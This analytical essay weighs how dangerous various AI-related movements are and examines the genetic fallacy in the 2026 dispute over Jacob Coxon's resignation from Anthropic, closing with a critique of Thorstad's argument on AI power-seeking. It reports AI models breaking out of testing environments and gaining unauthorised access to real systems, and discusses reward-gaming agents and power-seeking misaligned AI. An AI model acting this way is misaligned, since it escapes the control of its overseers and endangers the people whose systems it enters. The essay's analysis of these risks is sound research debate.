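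Organised opponents of data centres in Indianapolis have turned to elections. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors in April to expect a fight at the polls.

### The people who believe and do nothing violent

A list of attackers can't show how dangerous a belief is, because it leaves out everyone who holds the belief and attacks nobody. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), polls show that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future impact, mainly because of its effects on work and human relationships. That is well over 100 million adults. Opposition to data centres was also widespread around Indianapolis, but it had not turned violent before the shooting, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands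 by data center after shooting* (2026).

Suppose that only 1 per cent of American adults, or about 2.7 million people, think AI will probably kill everyone, and that one of them carries out an attack in a given year. If the rate among other adults is one in 27 million, the belief is associated with a tenfold higher risk, but any particular believer is still almost certainly not violent. Critics who talk of radicalisation tend to focus on the tenfold difference, while activists focus on the millions of believers who attack no one.

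Nobody knows the real ratio. Estimating it from attacks on AI executives alone would be a mistake, because the attackers nearly always dislike AI, just as people who attack abortion clinics nearly always oppose abortion. A fair study would count all the violence that believers commit, whoever the victims are, and compare it with violence by similar people who don't share the belief. The Zizians, by contrast, seem never to have numbered more than a few dozen, and several have been charged with serious violence, which is an extraordinarily high rate.

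People also disagree about whether peaceful groups make violence more or less likely. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to restrain them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gives this some historical support, noting that the Luddites turned to violence after people ignored their concerns. Sun makes a similar argument about office workers, who mostly have no union to negotiate for them when an employer brings in AI.

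Moreno-Gama's case could support either side. He spent time among people who warned of extinction, but moderators in both groups discouraged him from talking about violence. If he did what prosecutors allege, the moderators failed to stop him, but nobody can know how many others such moderators have stopped.

### When the danger depends on the forecast

Police records and surveys can show whether a movement's members are violent without any estimate of the risk from superintelligence, because a firebomb is harmful whether or not AI will kill everyone. But judging the harm from a policy, such as whether a ban on AI or a refusal to regulate it would be disastrous, requires some view of what AI will do.

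If the air strike Yudkowsky proposes had a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people, it would kill 40 million people on average. If it also removed a risk that AI will kill all eight billion people, it would save more lives than it took whenever that risk was above 0.5 per cent (0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million). If the strike worked only one time in ten, because the target country usually rebuilt its data centre underground, the risk would have to be above 5 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is far higher, but someone who puts it at one in a million should regard his proposal as monstrous.

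The same arithmetic applies to Andreessen's argument. Suppose that slowing AI by a year delays new medicines and a million people die as a result. The delay is still justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000, counting only people alive today. If it doesn't lower the chance at all, those people die for nothing and Andreessen is right about the deaths, though "murder" is still the wrong word.

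Torres fears that longtermists neglect climate change, but Brennan points out that Toby Ord puts the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand, which would be a strong reason to act if nothing else were riskier. Ord ranks AI higher because he puts its risk at one in ten. These estimates aren't part of longtermist ethics, so people who think AI is harmless and climate change is deadly could accept all of longtermist ethics and do the opposite of what Ord recommends.

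Some harm from policy doesn't depend on forecasts in this way. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that excitement about AGI displaces democratic oversight and turns extreme risk-taking by private investors into an ethical duty. If a few companies gain power over everyone else, that is domination even if their products work perfectly. The criticism fits Andreessen well but fits longtermists who want governments to license AI companies much less well, although Belsunces Gonçalves puts both under the same heading. Successionism is another exception, since a successionist and a critic could agree exactly on what AI will do and still disagree about whether replacing humanity would be a harm.

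The critics' own proposals should be tested in the same way. Brennan quotes Torres calling on people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and replies that for most of history half of all children died before the age of 15. Torres may not mean this literally, but a literal halt would probably do more harm than most of what Torres attributes to longtermists. Torres also tells readers that they don't hate effective altruism enough. This is harsher language than most longtermists use about anyone, though no violence is known to have resulted from it.

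### Verdicts

The table gives a judgement for each movement and each meaning of "dangerous", with the strength of the evidence in brackets.

| Movement | Violence by adherents | Harm as policy | Harm to its own adherents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism | Low (moderate) | Possible, mainly through extreme security measures (weak) | Low (weak) |
| AI safety movement | Low in general, high in one isolated group (moderate) | Grave if governments risk war over a false alarm (depends on forecasts) | Real in small closed groups (moderate) |
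| Effective accelerationism | No known attacks (weak) | Grave if advanced AI is dangerous (depends on forecasts) | Little sign of it (weak) |
| AI successionism | No known attacks (weak) | Grave by most people's values if powerful people act on it (weak) | Little sign of it (weak) |
| Militant opposition to AI | Real but rare (strong that attacks occur, weak on how far beliefs cause them) | Little influence so far (weak) | Possible, through prison or hunger strikes (weak) |
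| Critics such as Torres | No known attacks (weak) | Grave if anyone literally halted innovation (moderate) | Little sign of it (weak) |

The table does not include the FTX fraud, which is the best reason for caution about longtermists and effective altruists who handle other people's money.

Accelerationists have been peaceful so far, but their movement is only a few years old, and investors who share its aims have influence in the White House. People who are getting what they want from the government have little reason to use violence, so this record is weak evidence of how accelerationists would act if a government closed the laboratories.

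## Dismissing an argument because of its source

A movement can have violent members, rich patrons and a strange history and still be right about AI. In September 2026, American officials and activists answered a series of warnings about AI mainly by attacking effective altruism, which they blamed for the warnings. Some of what they said gave people a reason to trust the warnings less, but much of the rest was the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its source.

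### The genetic fallacy and its relatives

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a claim is false, or an argument bad, merely from its origin. The American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave an early statement of it in a 1934 textbook on logic and scientific method. Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) credits them with coining the term, but Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says only that it probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. The term originally had a narrower meaning than it does today, referring to the confusion of a scientific theory's history with an analysis of its logical structure. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists find out whether benzene is a ring by studying benzene itself.

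The Blog of the APA gives the example of someone who concludes that smoking bans are a bad idea because Nazi Germany restricted smoking. But there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. For the same reason, tracing transhumanism to eugenics can't show that life extension is impossible or wrong.

People can also make the mistake in a speaker's favour. Klement imagines a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign donations. Voters may admire her courage, but her courage doesn't show that her position is right.

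An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim. Textbooks often treat the genetic fallacy as a variety of ad hominem, but it can dismiss a claim because of its origin without attacking anyone. "Yudkowsky has no degree, so he is wrong about superintelligence" is ad hominem, while "Superintelligence is an idea from science fiction, so it will never happen" is the genetic fallacy.

Guilt by association means rejecting a claim because disreputable people also believe it. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Donald Trump posted that the people who say AI will destroy the world "are the same people" who said this about climate change, which he called a hoax. The comparison also fails because climate change is real. A similar argument would be reasonable. If particular people had confidently predicted a series of disasters and been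 wrong, their next prediction would deserve less trust. To make that argument, Trump would have to name the people and list their predictions.

Debunking arguments also appeal to the source of a belief, but they aren't always fallacious. They conclude that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false, and they depend on a further claim about how reliably the source produces true beliefs.

### Arguments and testimony

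The source of a statement matters much more when the speaker is giving testimony, which relies on trust, than when he is making an argument. A bank shouldn't take a convicted fraudster's word about his income, but his proof in geometry is as good as anyone else's because a reader can check every step.

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky defends paying some attention to a belief's source, suggesting that the causes of a belief determine whether it is reliable. For example, people can't search through all the possible continuations when the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, but they trust the move because they understand how the program looks for good ones.

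Anyone may be able to check the premises of an argument about AI in principle, but few readers can train a model to do so. When an AI researcher describes how a new model behaves, most people have to take some premises on trust, and it is reasonable to consider who is making those claims. It is still unreasonable to reject the argument's other premises, or its logic, because of who made it.

Klement explains why a belief's origin can more easily support it than refute it. If someone saw a cat on a mat from a few feet away in good light, the cat is probably there, because sight is reliable in those conditions. A belief that came from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unjustified but could easily be true. To show from its origin alone that a belief is probably false, a critic would need to show that it came from an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces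 far more false beliefs than true ones. Such processes are rare. Grants and friendships may lead people to fear AI whether or not it is dangerous, but nobody has shown that they make people fear it mainly when it is safe.

### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The belief comes from process P.
2. P does not track the truth, so it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
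3. No independent evidence supports the belief.
4. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce invented a case in which all three premises can hold. Someone believes that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, then discovers that the belief came from a pill that makes people believe it. With no other evidence, they should suspend judgement until they have looked it up. Napoleon did lose, so a belief can be true even when the debunking argument against it is perfect.

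Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the standard form of such arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). His main worry is that they undermine too many beliefs. Peter Singer has used evolution to cast doubt on the feeling that it is wrong to push one man off a bridge to save five. But evolution has probably influenced many other moral beliefs, including some that Singer needs for his own view. Anyone who debunks beliefs this way has to show that the same process did not produce the beliefs they want to keep. A critic who attributes the fear of AI to social pressure has the same problem, since social pressure also acts on critics.

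The second premise is also harder to establish than it looks. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory causally explains his belief, but it is also his evidence for it. "You only think AI is dangerous because you work at an AI company" may be the same kind of explanation, since an engineer who works with AI models every day could have learned about the danger through that work.

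G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation against Elster, worried about a harder case. He had studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements true by definition and statements that depend on how the world is. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could defend his view, but he suspected that he would have defended the opposite one if he had gone to Harvard. Similarly, a student who came to fear extinction after joining an effective altruism group might wonder whether they would have come to fear biased software instead if they had joined an AI ethics laboratory, as a friend did.

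White doubts that the origin of a belief is much reason by itself to question it. On White's view, Cohen should be troubled most that equally capable people examined the same question and disagreed with him, which would be just as troubling if they had all studied in the same place. That seems right, but the history also suggests that the people at each university may not have reached their views independently, so the number who agree is weaker evidence that they are right.

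Amia Srinivasan offers another reply in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), where she argues that some people are "genealogically lucky". A child with observant and honest parents may acquire good judgement by luck, but it is still good judgement. An engineer who came across LessWrong at sixteen may likewise have been lucky, if what she read there was right. But an accelerationist who grew up among venture capitalists can also claim to have been lucky. Finding out which of them was lucky requires examining what they believe.

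The first premise of a debunking argument against the AI safety movement would be that people fear AI because donors and friends reward them for it. This may be true of some recent recruits, but not of everyone. Singer points out that Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, warned in the 1950s that machines might outdo their makers. Two pioneers of modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, became concerned after long careers outside the movement. The second premise is plausible for a donor who would pay for alarming research whatever the facts were. The third premise, that no independent evidence supports the fear of AI, is the most difficult to show because a critic has to examine the evidence about AI, which the debunking argument seemed to make unnecessary.

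### Why critics should still study origins

The best defence of genetic critique is that even sound arguments can mislead people when somebody has selected them. Suppose a man shows you ten real tosses of a coin, all heads. A fair coin does this only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024), so you might reasonably suspect the coin. But if he tossed it 10,000 times and showed you only the best run of ten, a fair coin would almost certainly have produced ten heads in a row somewhere.

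A movement that pays hundreds of clever people to look for reasons to fear AI will find some persuasive ones even if AI is fairly safe, and an industry that pays people to look for reasons for optimism will find those too. Readers can check every premise they see and still reach the wrong conclusion, because nobody had a reason to write some of the replies. This is a serious problem, and knowing who paid for the research helps readers notice it. The remedy is to look for the missing replies or pay someone to write them. The problem doesn't justify rejecting the arguments already available.

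An argument's origins can also show where to look for mistakes. Klement gives the example of a mathematician who believes he has proved a surprising theorem. If he finished the proof under great stress or pressure to publish, he has less reason to trust it and should go through it again. Many early writers on superintelligence imagined an ideal agent that pursues a single goal as efficiently as possible. A critic who knows this might check whether real AI systems resemble such an agent.

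Explaining where a belief came from can fully answer one kind of argument. People sometimes infer that a claim is true because many others believe it, and the best explanation for their agreement is that they have seen evidence. For example, hundreds of AI experts have signed statements about extinction, and people may naturally infer that these experts have evidence of the danger. A critic can properly reply that many of them read the same forums and depend on the same donors. If this explains their agreement better than evidence does, the inference fails. Klement stresses that this reply isn't the genetic fallacy, though it resembles it, because the original argument was itself about where the belief came from. The reply defeats that argument but leaves open whether AI is dangerous.

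Even Marx, whose followers did most to popularise criticising ideas by their origins, did not rely on origins alone. According to McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, Marx thought that Thomas Malthus falsified his conclusions to please the aristocracy, whereas David Ricardo was an honest enquirer. Yet he thought Ricardo's theory served the industrial bourgeoisie just as Malthus's served the aristocracy, and he criticised the content of both. McCarney concludes that defining ideology by its origin is a kind of genetic fallacy. Honest and dishonest people can both produce ideology, and a reader can't tell from their motives which of their economic claims are wrong.

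### How much a biased warning is worth

An example with invented figures shows how bias affects testimony. Suppose a listener thinks a claim about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9). Three people might warn her that it is true. A campaigner who worries easily would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. A more cautious engineer would give it with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.06 if it were false. A spokesman always gives the warning, whether or not the claim is true.

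| Invented figures | Warns if true | Warns if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Engineer | 0.6 | 0.06 | 10 | 53% | 5% |
| Spokesman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | Never silent |

To get the probability after a warning, the listener multiplies her original odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result to a probability. For the campaigner, 1/9 × 1.5 gives odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14 per cent. For the engineer, 1/9 × 10 gives odds of 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. The spokesman's warning leaves the probability at 10 per cent.

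If the claim is true, the campaigner is more likely than the engineer to warn her. His warning is weaker evidence only because he would probably have warned her even if it were false. His readiness to warn also makes his silence more informative than the engineer's, so she can worry a little less when he isn't worried.

Learning that a source is biased therefore removes evidence for a claim without providing evidence against it. The spokesman's warning would lower the probability of the claim only if he gave it more often when the claim was false, as in Klement's anti-reliable process. Someone who learns that a warning came from a biased source should return to what they believed before the warning. Many people go further and conclude that the danger is unreal, which is a probabilistic form of the genetic fallacy.

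Several warnings are worth more than one only if they are at least partly independent. A warning from a second, equally cautious engineer who had investigated separately would raise the probability from 53 to about 92 per cent. If she had just read the first engineer's post and believed it, her warning would add nothing.

Listeners don't know these probabilities in real life, but a rough guess at whether someone would have given the same warning anyway is usually more useful than a label such as "doomer" or "shill".

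### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, says that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The public had reason to listen, because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Singer, three days after Coxon's announcement Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that also called for slower development.

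Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was well placed to know what they believe, because he spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His testimony is much weaker evidence that they are right. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his further claim that executives express their fears in private and tone them down for the press. Outsiders have to take his word for that, because he didn't name the executives.

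Fortune mentions two current Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon's post. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is unusually good testimony about the lack of a plan, because he should know whether there is one and an employee has little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about his own employer. On the probability of extinction, he can offer only an informed opinion.

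Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports Coxon's response to the obvious suspicion that his warning was marketing. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and employees had to stay for six before their shares vested. If that is right, it largely rules out marketing as an explanation, though he may have wanted attention or already held the belief when he took the job. Giving up shares is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Admirers who treat his sacrifice as proof of the danger make Klement's mistake about the courageous politician.

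Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners in overseeing its models. This is a fairly good argument, and anyone can assess it by looking at other industries under similar pressure. Readers who thought he was revealing misconduct he had witnessed at Anthropic misunderstood him.

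Any single resignation also raises a selection problem. Suppose that the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if AI is fairly safe. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). One dramatic resignation would be almost certain whether or not the danger was real, so the public could learn very little from it. They could learn more from the number of resignations. On these figures, we would expect about five a year, so twenty-five would suggest that something had changed.

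### The campaign against effective altruism

The administration's reply began within a week. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told Jensen Huang of Nvidia on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax". At about the same time, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reproduces the post, which came from an account called DoWCTO, short for the chief technology officer of the Department of War, the administration's name for the department. Singer at first took it for satire. The slogan makes no checkable claim about AI and presents the question as a choice between two loyalties, although a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill people on both sides.

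Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, came closer to an argument when he told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". If he meant this as a reason to think AI is safe, he committed the genetic fallacy. If he meant only that effective altruists would make bad laws, he was making a claim about policy and would need to say which laws and what harm they would do.

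The White House memo that called the movement globalist and sectarian relied mostly on association. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo. It links Amodei to effective altruism through what it calls "the Anthropic knot", a set of ties that includes his sister's marriage to a former head of a philanthropy that funded AI safety. It also mentions abortion, veganism, shrimp, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried, without directly tying them to Amodei. He denies being an effective altruist. The family tie might be relevant if someone had to rely on his word about the movement, but his views on topics like veganism or shrimp have no bearing on whether his company can control its software.

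Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, made a better attempt when he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, in a post that Yáñez-Richards quotes in Spanish. He identified a feature that he thinks the two movements share, instead of only pairing their names. In his view, the old communist vanguard claimed special knowledge of history's inevitable course, the new one claims special knowledge of its probable course, and both conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. The comparison is still unfair to people who publish their reasoning for others to attack. Aviation regulators also restrict people on the basis of expert estimates of probability, and we find out whether they are right by examining the estimates.

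The Dossier attacks effective altruists' honesty, arguing that people who judge acts only by their results will lie whenever a lie does more good, especially if they think human extinction is at stake. This accusation would be relevant to their testimony, and the FTX fraud gives it some support. But it assumes that they believe in the danger, because nobody lies to prevent an extinction they don't expect. At most, it gives readers a reason to suspect exaggeration or invented details. The Dossier's example is also weak. Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel about AI doom, registered as a Republican to help make the issue bipartisan. The magazine calls this a "noble lie", but Shapira had announced the plan and his reason in public.

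### Network maps

Other critics looked at funding. An activist who writes as DataRepublican announced a map of the effective altruist network. The activist said that right-wing influencers had begun to ask whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign and had traced funding to nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models. Maps like this can be accurate, because grants are recorded, and useful, because a shared donor is a reason to doubt that several warnings are independent. But as with the ozone scientists and the eugenicists, a map of the network can't show whether its members are right.

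The essay that announced the map also contains a real objection, which would be just as strong if effective altruists had no money. DataRepublican argues that nobody can meaningfully calculate the value of the future. It is easy to invent a story in which something causes human extinction, and effective altruists supposedly need only show that the story's probability isn't zero, because any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite.

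This is a fair criticism of anyone who does reason that way, and longtermist philosophers also treat such reasoning as a paradox. But DataRepublican is wrong that effective altruists "do not need to document the causal chain". The best-known version of their argument about AI has six steps, and a critic can dispute each one. DataRepublican also claims that the catastrophes people try to prevent never happen, and gives preparing for a pandemic "that hasn't happened" as an example of misplaced priorities. The essay contradicts this claim a few paragraphs later by mentioning COVID-19.

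Torres, who shares almost none of DataRepublican's politics, had much the same suspicion. Torres described "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among TESCREAL believers to publicise Coxon's resignation, with a link to an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. Even if they did coordinate, that would not show whether the warning was true, because people coordinate publicity for both true and false claims.

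Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, came to a better conclusion from a similar starting point. He thinks the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (which he abbreviates to ERL) are a mixture of absurd ideas, and the number of "doomers" from these circles gives him pause. He had just read that Coxon spent formative years among rationalists in London. Yet he warns his readers that they "can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". His hesitation is also reasonable, since people who believe several absurd things may have poor judgement about the next one. How much this matters depends on whether the subjects are related. An engineer's views on insect suffering are weak evidence about his skill with software, whereas a series of failed predictions about AI would be strong evidence about his judgement on that subject.

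### Which claims anyone could check

Most of the claims in the September dispute fall somewhere between a fact on record and a matter of pure trust.

| Claim | How someone could check it | What supports it so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI models broke out of testing environments | Company logs, and the owners of the systems they entered | Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Effective altruist donors fund much AI safety research | Published grants | The grants |
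| Coxon left before his shares vested | His contract and dates of employment | His word to Axios |
| Anthropic had no plan yet | Internal documents | Hubinger's public reply |
| Executives are more afraid in private | Private messages, or the executives' own statements | Mainly trust in Coxon |
| Activists coordinated the publicity | Messages between the people who promoted Coxon's posts | Torres's suspicion and press reporting |
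| Grants explain why researchers fear AI | Researchers' views before and after they received grants | An association between grants and beliefs |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | The arguments and evidence about AI itself | Disputed arguments |

The claims that drew the most anger are mostly the least relevant to the danger. Proving that donors paid for the research, that Coxon's allies planned the publicity and that he is a rationalist would leave the last row of the table as uncertain as before. The disclosures in the first row are about AI, and the administration could have disputed what they meant.

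Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Trump and his allies attacked effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. This doesn't seem to have worked. Forlini reports that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began, and that 63 per cent of Americans in a *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most of them presumably had no connection with effective altruism, so attacking it gave them no reason to change their minds.

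### The same questions for optimists

A rule about sources is useful only if people also apply it to the speakers they like. Curi and Caputo report that Huang and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, are trying to build a more positive message about AI to win over a public that has turned against it. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, so he would probably praise AI whether or not it was dangerous. His praise is therefore about as strong evidence as the imaginary spokesman's warning. The same is true of the administration, which, Forlini notes, worries that slower development could bring down the stock market.

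None of this refutes Huang. If he argues that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, economists can check his reasons, and his shares in Nvidia have no bearing on whether he is right. People who readily dismiss Coxon as a rationalist should be just as ready to discount Huang as a salesman, and Huang's critics should be ready to hear Coxon's arguments. In practice, people are rarely this consistent. An anonymous Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". The donor offered no reasons, so the remark is very weak evidence.

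Amodei is harder to classify because he has interests both for and against a slowdown. A slowdown could cost Anthropic sales, which makes his call for one more credible. But strict rules could burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, and a reputation for caution may attract customers. When a speaker's interests are this mixed, an outsider learns little from them and might as well assess the argument itself.

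Critics of effective altruism use the same shortcuts. The New Republic introduces Yudkowsky as an associate of Peter Thiel and a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, and says he sees himself in a messianic light. These remarks could matter to someone deciding whether to join a group he led, but they have no bearing on whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

The same article makes a better argument about how effective altruists compare charities, using the example of an imagined programme that finds work for former prisoners at a cost of $10,000 a week. Bed nets against malaria cost $2 to $5 each, and about 600 of them save one child's life, so the same money could save between three and eight children. The magazine objects that such a ranking depends on how one weights different benefits. For example, counting every cancer patient equally would direct more research money to diseases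 of old age, while counting years of life would favour children. Effective altruists can answer that donors choose between such benefits whether or not they calculate them, but the objection needs an answer regardless of who makes it.

Longtermists could dismiss Torres, a former longtermist, as a bitter defector. Scholars of religion have long disagreed about how far to trust former members. The British sociologist Bryan Wilson argued that people who leave a religious movement are unreliable sources about it because they need to justify themselves. This is partly right, but people who stay have the same need. Without former members, outsiders would know very little about closed groups such as Leverage Research.

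Torres's past matters more to some claims than to others. It makes Torres a well-informed witness to what longtermists used to say to one another, though perhaps not an impartial one. Anyone can check Torres's quotations from Bostrom against the original, so those don't depend on Torres's motives. Admirers of a convert sometimes assume that the change of mind shows longtermism is false. It doesn't, since people have also left the AI ethics movement for AI safety, and the two kinds of convert can't both be right.

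People also tend to apply these tests unevenly without noticing. In 2002, the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues found that people rated themselves as less subject to a range of biases than the average American. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often someone can reasonably keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. This can be reasonable when there is specific evidence that the other side is more biased, such as a payment or a record of one-sided errors. A general feeling that opponents are biased isn't enough, because the opponents feel the same about the other side.

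### Attacking the argument itself

David Thorstad, an American philosopher, shows how to criticise a movement's main argument without mentioning its donors. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI systems will seek power and so disempower humanity. He uses a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. In 2021, Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps were true:

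| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is completely disempowered | 40% |
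| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six estimates gives about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent. Someone who knows only that Open Philanthropy employed him has a reason to check his numbers, but can't tell which to change. Thorstad identifies the steps he thinks are weak.

His target is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all want power because it helps with almost any goal. The third and fourth steps depend on this idea. Thorstad separates three claims that its defenders often run together:

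- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would therefore be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't establish the second, and the second doesn't establish the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument works only if AI agents care so little about everything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

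Defenders reply that AI agents may well end up with the wrong goals. Developers can reward the wrong thing by mistake. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. One that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that they involve very simple systems. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would also be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone. He also argues that Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorem about agents that keep their options open fails to establish the catastrophic claim.

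He thinks larger models are less likely to make crude mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is the weakest part of the paper. A model that gives the right answer to a moral question may still act differently when it has a task to finish. The models that broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026 could surely have explained why breaking in was wrong. Those incidents were very far from disempowering humanity, but they count against the idea that understanding human values is enough to make an agent respect them. Carlsmith's fourth step also requires only that *some* agents seek power, and safeguards are needed even if few do.

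Thorstad's distinction between the three claims holds despite these objections, and it gives those who expect a catastrophe more to prove. A reader persuaded to cut only the fourth estimate, from 65 to 13 per cent, would lower the total from about 5 per cent to 1. An opponent can dispute that cut by giving capable agents chances to gain power at other people's expense and counting how often they take them.
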